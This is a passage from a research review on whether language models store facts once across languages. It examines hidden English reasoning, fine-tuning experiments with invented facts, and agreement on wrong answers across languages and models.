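Once a model has written an answer, it can translate that answer into any language it writes well, however it stores the underlying fact. Diskind and colleagues saw this when they had the model work through several languages within a single response. The answer stayed the same after the first change of language in 99 per cent of cases. When the model answered directly in each language in separate conversations, its answers agreed only about half the time.

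Reasoning hidden from the tester can produce the same kind of agreement if, for example, the model reasons in English about both a Hindi question and its Hebrew translation.

Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, report that open reasoning models often default to reasoning in English when questions are in other languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reports that models reason mostly in English or Chinese and often translate the question near the start. The Gemini models that Bajpai and colleagues tested also reasoned almost entirely in English.

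Models don't always reason in English. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test of language models, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote seven of its nine reasoning texts for Japanese questions mainly in Japanese, but it often started in English when reasoning about Thai questions. So a tester can't assume that a closed model reasons in English, or that it uses the same language for every question.

Working through English also introduces errors. Saji and colleagues found that reasoning in English usually produced more correct answers to mathematics and science problems than reasoning in the question's language. But when models reasoned in English, mistranslation accounted for 77 per cent of the wrong answers to mathematics problems written in languages with little training text, and 30 per cent for well-resourced languages. These figures are approximate because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified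 the errors. Such errors could make a model look inconsistent across languages even if it stored every fact once.

### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Bajpai and colleagues ran two Gemini models with different amounts of reasoning. The gaps below are accuracy in the source language minus average accuracy in the other languages. For the exam questions, the source language is English:

| Model and reasoning setting | Gap, ECLeKTic | HAT score, ECLeKTic | Gap, exam questions |
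|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 13.3 points | 60.4% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 6.4 points | 81.7% | −1.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 13.4 points | 74.2% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 8.9 points | 84.0% | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 8.0 points | 84.6% | −1.4 points |

Reasoning removed the gap on exam questions but only narrowed it on facts from a single language's Wikipedia. The difference makes sense if reasoning helps a model more with working out an answer than with recalling an obscure name.

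Some of the improvement on facts has nothing to do with translation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of English factual questions, from 20.1 to 41.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 23.0 to 25.9. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they already hold, for instance when they write down related details that help them retrieve the answer. A test of the effect of language should therefore measure how much more reasoning helps in a weaker language than in a stronger one.

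*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning on accuracy with 938 questions on Korean culture and their English translations. Reasoning raised the accuracy of HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model, by 2.4 points in Korean and 6.8 in English. Qwen 3 32B, which did better in English, gained 2.0 points in Korean and 0.4 in English. Ko and colleagues conclude that reasoning narrows the gap between languages, though it hardly helped a third model, EXAONE.

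The largest of those gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning may have done little more than make the model answer more often. HCX declined to answer 44.9 per cent of the English questions without reasoning and 0.6 per cent with it. Among the questions it answered, it was right about 15.4 per cent of the time either way (8.5 out of 55.1 without reasoning, and 15.3 out of 99.4 with it). If the questions it had declined were harder, though, keeping the same accuracy while answering them would be a real improvement.

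### Names and scripts in English reasoning

Researchers can look more closely at open reasoning models, because they can read the models' reasoning and write part of it. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied five such models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. All five almost always reasoned in English, although the Qwen and GLM models sometimes used Chinese for Chinese questions.

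The researchers ran a regression on accuracy that controlled for the model, the fact's source language and how well the model reads the language of the question, which they measured with a reading test that needs no outside knowledge. Questions in the same script as the source language were 12.1 points more likely to get a correct answer on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points more likely on MultiLoKo. After controlling for script, accuracy did not differ significantly between questions in the source language and questions in a related one.

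The language of the question thus still mattered when the models reasoned in English, which it should not have if they had turned every question into the same English text. This is evidence against hidden translation explaining all consistency in reasoning models. It also weakens the case for wholly separate stores, because those predict an advantage for the source language over others in its script. But the regression compares questions that may differ in other ways, and translations between scripts are probably more ambiguous.

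In a second experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues began each model's English reasoning with the question's key name in its source-language spelling. As a control, they used the same opening without the name. Averaged over three models, including the name raised ECLeKTic accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. This closed between about an eighth and two-fifths of the gap between the two groups, depending on the model.

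This supports the reply that native wording triggers shared knowledge, since the rest of the reasoning stayed in English. But most of the gap remains unexplained, whereas putting the original names in the question closed most of a similar gap in Gemini 2.0. Bandarkar and colleagues also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Accuracy improved modestly, by 0.8 points for Qwen3-30B on ECLeKTic, with larger gains across scripts. The examples were not meant to teach the facts in the test, so the models probably already had some knowledge that they had failed to use.

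### Settings that limit hidden translation

The cleanest way to test a closed model is with no reasoning, where the company still allows it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a reasoning budget of zero, and GPT-5 used no reasoning tokens on SimpleQA at its "minimal" setting. A "low" setting is not enough, because Gemini 3 Flash narrowed the gap nearly as much at "low" as by default.

The tester also has to prevent translation in the visible answer. On ECLeKTic, Bajpai and colleagues asked for only the answer, and a tight limit on output length would help to enforce this. Web search also has to be off.

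If the model tends to skip reasoning on easy questions, keeping only the answers with zero reported reasoning tokens favours those questions. A tester who filters this way should compare the same questions in both languages and report how many they dropped.

Telling the model to reason in the language of the question is less reliable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that models may ignore the instruction and return to English. It describes an alternative, inserting a short phrase in the desired language at the start of the reasoning, but this requires editing text that closed models normally hide.

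## Fine-tuning on invented facts in one language

Even with reasoning and search switched off, a model may answer correctly in a target language because its training data included the fact in that language. An invented fact removes this possibility. If a model learns in English that a made-up woman lived in Kraków and then answers "Kraków" when asked in French, it can't be using a separate French copy of the fact, because no French text about her exists.

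Real facts are hard to isolate, even for researchers who control the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts. When they deleted only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the model could still learn the facts from other Persian sentences. After they deleted every sentence that named the subject, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian.

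Apparent transfer was also much higher when the researchers drew the wrong answer options at random. With random options, a model can match a Persian name to an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. Invented facts solve the problem of deletion, but a model can still guess the answers. It can also succeed through an English pivot or because names and numbers look the same in both languages.

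### One hundred facts taught to GPT-4o-mini

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a closed model in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, which Peking University says appeared in the journal PNAS that December. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to teach GPT-4o-mini 100 facts about an imaginary future, and repeated the experiment on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The answer to one question, about how people track their health in 2048, is "genetic analytics". GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, with instructions to keep the answers to a word or two and avoid unusual names. The team used Google Translate to translate them into 16 other languages.

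Ten of the 17 languages are high-resource, meaning here that each makes up at least 0.1 per cent of a large collection of web text. The other seven, including Tamil, Welsh and Zulu, are low-resource. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model in each language for 12 passes over the facts, with a batch size of 1 and a learning-rate multiplier of 1.8. They then asked reworded questions in all the languages and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had answered about 0.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

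After learning the facts in English, the model answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly in English but only 19 per cent in Zulu. Facts generally transferred better to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones, and relatively well among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Llama showed the same pattern.

Some of the usual reasons for failure don't apply to the Zulu result. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet, and the questions contain no rare names with uncertain spellings. The model could also read simple Zulu, since it answered 84 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly in that language. Around 80 per cent is a better standard for Zulu than 97, because accuracy levelled off there even when the researchers taught the facts directly in low-resource languages. The gap between 80 and 19 per cent is still large, and is good evidence that most of what the model learned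 in English was not available to it in Zulu.

It is less clear whether the 19 per cent represents transfer of meaning. By a count of the published questions, 24 of the 100 answers are years, which are written with the same digits in English and Zulu. A model that transferred only the years would score 24 per cent, and one that answered "2040" to every question about a date would score 9 per cent. Some other answers are easy to guess, such as solar power as the main energy source in 2040.

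The low score before training does not rule out guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored zero in English, even though one question asked about the global language in 2030 and the listed answer was "English". It probably answered in a form that the judge did not accept. Fine-tuning taught it to give short, futuristic answers, and that habit alone could have raised its score in every language. Wang and colleagues could have measured this effect by teaching the model half of the facts and asking about the other half.

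Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is harder to explain by guessing. They taught the model one answer in a high-resource language and a conflicting answer in a low-resource language, then asked the question in other languages. With English and Turkmen, 90 per cent of the Danish answers matched the English version. The average across the languages they asked in was 70.2 per cent. If the model stored Danish facts entirely separately, that store would contain neither answer, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned in another language.

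The preference for English is consistent with an English pivot. But across all 70 pairings of a high-resource and a low-resource language, the answer from the high-resource language usually prevailed, and nine of the ten high-resource languages were not English. A strict pivot could explain this only if facts taught in, say, Korean reach the English-like form more easily than facts taught in Tamil.

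### Invented people in open models

Lasik and colleagues used facts that are much harder to guess. For the invented half of their benchmark, CLKT_X, they made up 400 people with common Polish names. Each has a birth year between 1800 and 1940, a death year, and a home in one of Poland's 20 largest cities. The researchers fine-tuned open models on questions and answers about all 400 people in English and about 200 of them in a target language. They stopped training once a model answered 90 per cent of the validation questions correctly. They then asked the model about the other 200 people in the target language, with ten wordings for each of three facts, or 6,000 questions in all.

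| Target language | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.1% | 36.0% | 46.8% | 26.6% |
| Italian | 34.1% | 38.5% | 46.1% | 27.9% |
| Polish | 37.1% | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 24.9% | 18.3% | 26.6% | 16.2% |
| Japanese | 23.2% | 12.6% | 14.9% | 7.8% |

The best result was 46.8 per cent, for Llama 8B in French. The same model scored 26.6 per cent in Chinese and 14.9 per cent in Japanese. But on real people, more than 85 per cent of its correct English answers were also correct in each of these languages. Some of that agreement therefore probably came from learning the same facts separately in several languages.

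Guessing explains very little of these scores. A random choice among 20 cities is right 5 per cent of the time and a random guess at a year less than 1 per cent, so a model that only guessed would score about 2 per cent overall. Even Qwen's 7.8 per cent in Japanese is well above that. However, the published standard errors, of at most 0.64 points, are too small because they were calculated as if the ten wordings of a question were independent. If a model always gave the same answer to all ten, the true error would be about three times as large.

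Surface links are a more serious alternative. The researchers chose Polish names and cities partly because other languages often leave them unchanged, and the years are written in digits. A model could therefore learn that a certain name goes with "Kraków" and repeat the city whenever the name appears, without connecting the English word "lived" to its French equivalent. Its scores for years and cities give some indication of whether this happened:

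| Target language | Llama 8B, years | Llama 8B, cities |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.1% | 66.1% |
| Italian | 40.3% | 57.7% |
| Polish | 18.3% | 47.2% |
| Chinese | 18.4% | 42.9% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | 27.3% |

Cities transferred better than years in every language, and the gap was far larger than the 5 per cent chance of guessing a city. One possible reason is that each person has one city but two years. To give the city, the model only has to recognise that the question calls for one, while to give the right year it also has to distinguish birth from death. If this is the reason, some of the success with cities came from linking a name to a city rather than from understanding the relation between them. There are also far more possible years than cities, which could make years harder to recall from a weak memory. Counting how often the model gave the death year instead of the birth year would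 help separate these explanations.

Llama 8B recalled more than twice as many cities in French as in Japanese. A surface link between two unchanged strings should work about as well in either language, so such links can't fully explain the results. The language around the name evidently affected whether the model could use what it had learned.

### Teaching half the people in both languages

The training may have created some of the sharing that the test measures. A model trained on facts about 200 people in both English and French can learn that a name goes with the same answers in either language. Blum and colleagues found that transfer in their small models rose with the proportion of facts stated in both languages. This objection doesn't apply to the main GPT-4o-mini experiment, in which each copy of the model learned the facts in only one language.

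The bilingual half can't be the only cause, though, because it was the same for every model and the results differed widely. In French, Llama 8B scored 20 points higher than Qwen, a model of the same size. A version of Llama 8B trained further on Polish text scored 42.4 per cent in Polish, compared with 27.9 for the ordinary version. Further training on Japanese text brought a smaller gain, and further training on Chinese text brought none.

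Lasik and colleagues also trained some models on translations and instructions before teaching them the invented facts. This training used a loss term that pulls the internal states for a sentence and its translation closer together. The added training raised Llama 3B's score from 18.3 to 31.4 per cent in Chinese and from 27.5 to 47.7 per cent in Polish. In Bielik, a Polish model that learned the facts in Polish, it raised the Czech score from 15.4 to 37.5 per cent. Llama 1B did not improve.

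We would expect these gains if more similar internal states help a model use facts learned in one language when answering in another. But the training also gave the models practice in the target language, which could have helped by itself. A better comparison would train another copy of the model on the same text without the loss term that pulls the internal states together. To find out how much the bilingual half contributes, a tester could reduce the number of people whose facts are taught in both languages from 200 to zero and measure how far the score falls.

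### Translated names in CLiKA

An older test gave much lower scores. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, introduced CLiKA, which has 400 invented places on 20 invented continents. The models learned in English which continent each place is on, and learned half of these facts in another language too. In this test the names change between languages ("Tempest Hollow" becomes *Sturmhain* in German), so the researchers also taught the models to translate every name.

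Gao and colleagues measured transfer as the share of correct English answers that were also correct in the other language, minus the 5 per cent expected from guessing. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 12 per cent in French, 8 in German and zero in Chinese and Japanese. Training all of a model's weights, instead of a small added set, did not improve transfer overall. Models had agreed closely across languages on real facts, and Gao and colleagues concluded that this agreement probably came from overlapping training text.

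That conclusion may be too strong, because a CLiKA question tests more than recall. To answer in German, the model has to connect *Sturmhain* with Tempest Hollow, recall the continent and translate the continent's name into German, all without writing out any intermediate steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test may therefore underestimate transfer. In a small follow-up, they asked what year an invented city was founded, so only the city's name needed translating. The German score rose to 26 per cent, but the Chinese score stayed at about 1 per cent.

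Lasik and colleagues found errors in the test as well. Some different English names had the same translation, and some invented names had translations that were the names of real places. Many models also failed to learn the translations. After fine-tuning, Llama 8B translated none of the names correctly into Chinese, so its CLiKA score in Chinese is almost no evidence of whether it shares facts across languages.

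In French, however, Llama 8B translated 89 per cent of the names correctly but answered only 7 per cent of the CLiKA questions correctly, hardly better than guessing, so poor translation does not explain the result. In CLKT_X, where the names stay the same, it answered 46.8 per cent correctly. The two tests differ in other ways, including the number of training examples, but the contrast suggests that much of the transfer in CLKT_X depends on unchanged names. It also suggests that a model can translate a name when asked and still not use the translation to recall a fact.

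### Invented facts in the original training

A model normally learns a fact from many different documents, mixed with text on other subjects, whereas these models were fine-tuned on a short list of questions and answers shown repeatedly. Such training can change a model abruptly. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on false answers to 50 common-sense questions, its accuracy on those questions in English fell to around 40 per cent after a single pass through the training data. Knowledge acquired this way may be tied more closely to the wording of the training questions than ordinary knowledge is, in which case fine-tuning experiments would underestimate how well a model normally transfers facts between languages.

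Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by putting invented facts into a model's original training. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic text, to which they added short documents stating 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They spelled the names in Arabic letters in the Arabic documents, so no name looked the same in both languages.

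Their score compares the value of reading a fact in the other language with the value of reading it in the language of the question. If accuracy in language A is

accuracy = α + β_A × (times seen in A) + β_B × (times seen in B)

then the score is β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. At 100 per cent, an Arabic document would help the model answer in English as much as an English document does. The actual score was 0.9 per cent for a model of 360 million parameters and 5.9 per cent for one of 7 billion. These models hardly transferred facts at all, so the low scores in the other tests are probably not just a side effect of fine-tuning.

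Gaber and colleagues then replaced Arabic with a second copy of English in which every token had a different number. The two "languages" had the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common, and the score was about zero at both model sizes. When the researchers made each token and its copy share half of their initial representation, the score rose to 82.7 per cent. Shared tokens helped only if they had the same meaning in both languages. Replacing Arabic words with their English translations, in the Arabic word order, raised the smaller model's score to 12.6 per cent, but spelling Arabic in English letters had no effect.

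This is strong evidence that surface links matter, though perhaps only in models trained like these. The Arabic text was machine-translated from English web pages, but the researchers made sure the models never saw the same page in both languages, whereas ordinary web text includes many pages along with their translations. In the test with two copies of English, however, using the same documents for both copies did not help. Mixing English and Arabic words within documents raised the score to only 2.2 per cent at best, but the researchers tried this only in the smaller model. Commercial models are also much larger and train on far more text.

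### Partial transfer and model size

Llama 8B scored 46.8 per cent in French, far above the 2 per cent expected from guessing, so facts learned in English affected its answers in French. This counts against wholly separate stores, which would have produced a score near 2 per cent. But more than half of the answers were wrong, although the model had passed the 90 per cent validation threshold for learning the facts. The simplest version of the shared-features explanation, in which a fact learned once is equally available in every language, is therefore wrong for these models too.

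Results between these extremes fit several accounts. A model might store a fact once but retrieve it less easily when asked in French, or it might link a name to an answer only when the spelling stays the same. The results also fit an English pivot, since CLKT_X and CLiKA mostly taught facts in English. Wang and colleagues taught the facts in all 17 languages, so the individual answers from their test could show whether any fact passed between, for example, Spanish and Portuguese without being available in English.

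If larger models transferred invented facts between languages better, that would support Anthropic's finding that the larger of its two models shares more features across languages. A larger model can do better on real facts by remembering more of what it read in each language. With invented facts, researchers can ensure that every model has learned the facts equally well in the source language and has never read the tested ones in the target language. A larger model might still do better because it writes better French, so researchers could compare its French scores on facts taught only in English with those on facts taught in French.

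The results so far don't show a clear rise with model size. In CLKT_X, Llama 8B did better than Llama 1B in French and Italian, but the smallest model was the best of the three in Polish and Japanese. The 8B model also comes from an earlier release than the other two, and a small model may need more passes to reach the 90 per cent threshold, which would give it more practice with the bilingual examples. Gaber and colleagues' increase from 0.9 to 5.9 per cent is no more reliable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller model runs from −5.5 to 7.4, and the increase disappears under an alternative calculation that allows for diminishing returns from repetition, which gives 0.15 per cent for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger.

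### Which closed models outsiders can still fine-tune

Few outsiders can now run this test on OpenAI's models. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop accepting them from those organisations too in early January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so researchers who have already taught a model invented facts can keep questioning it until then.

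The choice of models is also narrow. According to a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, only versions of GPT-4.1 could still be trained on example answers. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for removal on 23 October 2026. An existing customer could still train GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1 on the same facts before January, to compare two sizes of closed model. But OpenAI doesn't disclose their sizes, and both are well behind its current models.

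Microsoft, which separately sells access to some of OpenAI's models, said in February 2026 that it would let current customers continue to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Those customers may be able to repeat the 2025 experiment on the same model and add the missing control for guessing.

Google's Gemini can also be fine-tuned through an API. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes using this API to improve translation for languages with little training text, such as Mandan, a Native American language. The same API could be used to teach Gemini invented facts. However, the study trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, at a size setting of 1. If facts taught this way failed to transfer to other languages, a tester would need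 to try larger adapters before concluding that Gemini keeps its languages separate.

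## The same wrong answer in several languages

The same wrong answer in several languages looks like better evidence of a common source than the same correct answer does. Separate copies of a fact could agree on the correct answer because it is true, but that wouldn't explain agreement on a particular mistake. If a model answers in both Hindi and Hebrew that Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1987, when the right year is 1992, two separate copies would both have to be wrong in the same way. How much better the evidence is depends on how likely separate copies were to share that mistake anyway.

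### Agreement in 61 languages

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, used GPT-4o to translate well-known English tests, giving versions in 61 languages. Their consistency measure is the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not it is right. They argue that similar responses, "even when incorrect", are a sign of shared representations. The results for GPT-4o, averaged over languages or pairs of languages, include:

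| Test | Accuracy | Consistency, all pairs | Consistency with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 93.6% | 90.3% | 94.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 87.3% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.8% | 74.6% | 79.3% |
| BMLAMA (facts) | 66.9% | 66.2% | 74.7% |

Consistency across all pairs is within 5 points of accuracy on each of these tests. Han and colleagues also found that more accurate models were generally more consistent. But on two harder tests, GPT-4o was much more accurate than two of Google's Gemma models and less consistent. They take this to mean that GPT-4o's correct answers overlapped less across languages.

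Gemma 3 1B is another exception that counts against their reading. It had the highest consistency of any model on MultiNLI, at 86.2 per cent, but its accuracy was 32.7 per cent, about what guessing among three options would give. It probably chose the same option nearly every time, as Aya did after researchers altered its internal states. A model that does this gives the same wrong answers in every language without understanding the question in any of them.

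Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models in the comparison, shows a subtler version of this. It answered 26.9 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, barely above chance, yet its answers matched across languages 49.2 per cent of the time. Even if all its correct answers matched, it must have given the same wrong answer on at least 22 per cent of questions. Independent errors would produce about 18 per cent. The difference may come from the scoring, which for this model selects the option whose text has the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. An option made of common words could be selected in many languages even if the model knows nothing about the subject.

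### What chance predicts

Suppose a model answers four-option questions, such as those in MMLU, with 70 per cent accuracy in each of two languages, and its errors in the two languages are independent. It is right in both on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent of questions, and wrong in both on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If it picks among the three wrong options at random, it gives the same wrong answer in both languages on a third of that 9 per cent, or 3 per cent of all questions. The baseline for total agreement is therefore 52 per cent.

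GPT-4o's actual agreement was 68.4 per cent, but this doesn't show that it repeated its mistakes more often than chance. If its accuracy was exactly 70 per cent in both languages, all of these combinations would give the same total:

| Agreement when both answers are wrong | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.4% | 28.4% | 0% |
| One time in three (chance) | 61.3% | 21.3% | 7.1% |
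| Always | 54.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

In the middle row, the model chooses among the wrong options entirely at random. The excess agreement comes from getting the same questions right and wrong across languages, which would also happen with a separate store for each language if some facts were more popular than others.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a score that adjusts for accuracy and works on models behind an API. In its simple form, which ignores the model's probabilities, the score is

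(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the GPT-4o example, this gives (68.4 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.34. But the adjustment does not remove the effect of popularity. In the earlier example of two separate stores with 50 per cent accuracy, the model was right in both languages on 41 per cent of questions and wrong in both on 41 per cent. With four options and random errors, the answers would agree on 54.7 per cent of questions, against an expected 33.3 per cent. The score would be 0.32, almost as high as GPT-4o's, although the stores are wholly separate.

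A better measure for this purpose is the share of questions answered wrong in both languages where the wrong answer is the same. On four-option questions, random errors would match one time in three, however popular the facts are.

### Wrong answers in two other studies

Diskind and colleagues found that working through many languages raised consistency by 6 points more than the gain in accuracy explained. They don't report a separate consistency rate for pairs in which both answers were wrong, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. With the new method, about 28 per cent of answers were wrong, so both answers were wrong in at most about 28 per cent of pairs. If the extra 6 points could come only from those pairs, the share of them with matching wrong answers must have risen by at least 20 points.

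The most likely cause of this large change is the procedure, which uses the same thirteen languages for every question, whatever its language. When the model reasoned only in the question's language before answering, the unexplained gain was 1.7 points.

Manev compared whole distributions of answers, which could in principle reveal a shared second choice or a shared mistake. Across four open-weight models, the average distance between two languages' distributions ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. But these distances combine right and wrong answers, and many questions have several right answers, such as those about a person's occupation.

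Sampling noise also accounts for some of the distance. Even if a model had the same 60–40 preference in two languages, two sets of ten answers would still be about 0.13 or 0.15 apart on average, depending on the base of the logarithm. Manev also built a separate step that judges whether each answer is correct. Applying it before comparing the distributions would show whether the errors match.

### Mistakes that every model makes

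A rate above one in three is not by itself evidence of shared concepts, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option on each question attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. Two unconnected stores would then agree on 59 per cent of the questions they both get wrong (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²).

Wrong options that attract many models are common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 models were wrong on 160 of the questions. If they had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23 per cent of their answers. Its actual share varied widely between that level and 100 per cent. A few of these questions could have mistakes in the answer key, which would make a correct model look wrong in every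 language.

Faulty translation, by contrast, can lead several models to the same wrong answer in one language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found subtle errors in the human translations of a mathematics test by looking for questions that most strong models failed. A mistranslation into Japanese would not explain why a model also gives the same wrong answer in Hindi.

The other common cause is the training text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about the features of 300 writing systems. The models wrongly attributed or denied features in nearly the same pattern, although they came from different companies and shared little except text from the same web. If a misconception is widespread in both Hindi and Hebrew text, a model could likewise learn it separately in each language.

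### One model in two languages, two models in one

Different models share no internal parts unless one derives from the other, so their shared mistakes give an estimate of how often the questions and text on the web can produce the same wrong answer without shared concepts. The useful comparison is between how often a model gives the same wrong answer in different languages and how often it gives the same wrong answer as other models in a single language.

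*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models, many of them proprietary, answering 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was about 60 per cent, close to the 59 per cent in the example above. For a second set of 349 models, answering questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

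More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on the first set predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. It would therefore be unremarkable for a strong model to repeat its own mistakes across languages 70 per cent of the time.

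Models also tend to fail on the same questions. If p₁ and p₂ are two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, both models are wrong on a share of questions equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used classifiers that read open models' internal activity as the models judged claims. They measured average correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family. If two models from different families each get 30 per cent of questions wrong, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share that both get wrong from 9 to about 14.5 per cent. If their wrong answers match in 60 per cent of those cases, they would give the same wrong answer on almost 9 per cent of all questions, nearly three times the chance baseline. This estimate combines results from different tests, so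 it is only a guide to the size of the effect.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, compared the two kinds of agreement directly. They gave eight open Gemma and Qwen models 13,844 exam questions in each of 20 languages and calculated the accuracy-adjusted score from the probabilities of all four options. Every model tended to agree with itself across languages more than with the other models in the same language. The result held when they compared each model only with the nearest-sized model in the other family.

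This is the best evidence of its kind, but the score counts shared right answers as well as shared errors. The advantage was also less clear with an older measure of agreement, which showed no significant difference for Qwen3 1.7B. A model can also have the same habits in every language, such as a preference for option A or a characteristic level of confidence. Shuffling the options separately in each language would control for the preference for option A.

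Mishra and colleagues found that self-agreement rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.79 over the eight models. That fits Anthropic's claim that a larger model shares more features between languages. But larger models are usually more accurate, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agree more with other models. The trend would be better evidence of sharing if self-agreement rose faster than agreement between models. In two of the Qwen models, language pairs with higher scores also had more similar internal states. This gives some support to a link with shared representations, though more training text could raise both.

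A cleaner test would count only matching errors and add a third comparison, between two different models in two different languages. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Answers compared | Same wrong option when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Model A in Hindi and model A in Hebrew | 75% |
| Model A in Hindi and model B in Hindi | 64% |
| Model A in Hindi and model B in Hebrew | 60% |

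The last row estimates the effect of tempting options and worldwide misconceptions. Using the same language adds 4 points, perhaps because of errors in Hindi text or in the Hindi translation. Using the same model adds 15 points, which would be evidence against separate stores, but not proof. A company may train its model on machine translations of its English data, which would copy an error into every language, or train the model to answer consistently across languages. An English pivot would also produce the same mistakes in Hindi and Hebrew.

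### Closed models

Nobody appears to have published this full comparison for a closed model. *SWORD* (2026), a test of whether models reject distorted facts, has a similar design. It includes Gemini 2.5 Flash and measures agreement across languages within a model and between models within a language. But it counts only statements that the models judged correctly, so it leaves out the errors.

Questions without a right answer can partly substitute for shared wrong answers, because correctness can't explain agreement across languages on them either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how models would vote in Swiss referendums when prompted in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes and Claude on 93.8 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for Llama and 50.0 per cent for Mistral.

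Some answers would match by chance here too, because there are only two options. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time in each language, so independent answers would all match on only about 13 per cent of votes. Grok's 83.3 per cent is less impressive because it voted no so often that independent answers would have matched on about 61 per cent.

GPT-5.4's result is hard to explain by unconnected opinions in each language. But a model might have learned one general outlook from the company's later training and applied it in every language, without sharing much factual knowledge across languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) supports the idea that such dispositions carry over between languages. Judgements about a set of stories correlated at 0.88 on average between two languages in the same model, and at 0.81 between two models in the same language. The difference is statistically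 clear but small, and such judgements may behave quite differently from mistakes about founding years.

### Mistakes that pass through English

Some errors could show that a model works through English, as well as pointing to a common source. The English word "spring" can mean a season or a place where water comes out of the ground, while German uses *Frühling* for the first and *Quelle* for the second. If a model asked in German about a *Quelle* answered about the season, it would probably have gone through the English word. The same confusion in Japanese, which also has separate words, would strengthen the case.

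*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) looked for this type of confusion in vocabulary. One example is a French sentence in which trees are tied together with *cravates*. The English word "tie" can mean a necktie or something used for binding, but *cravate* doesn't have the second meaning.

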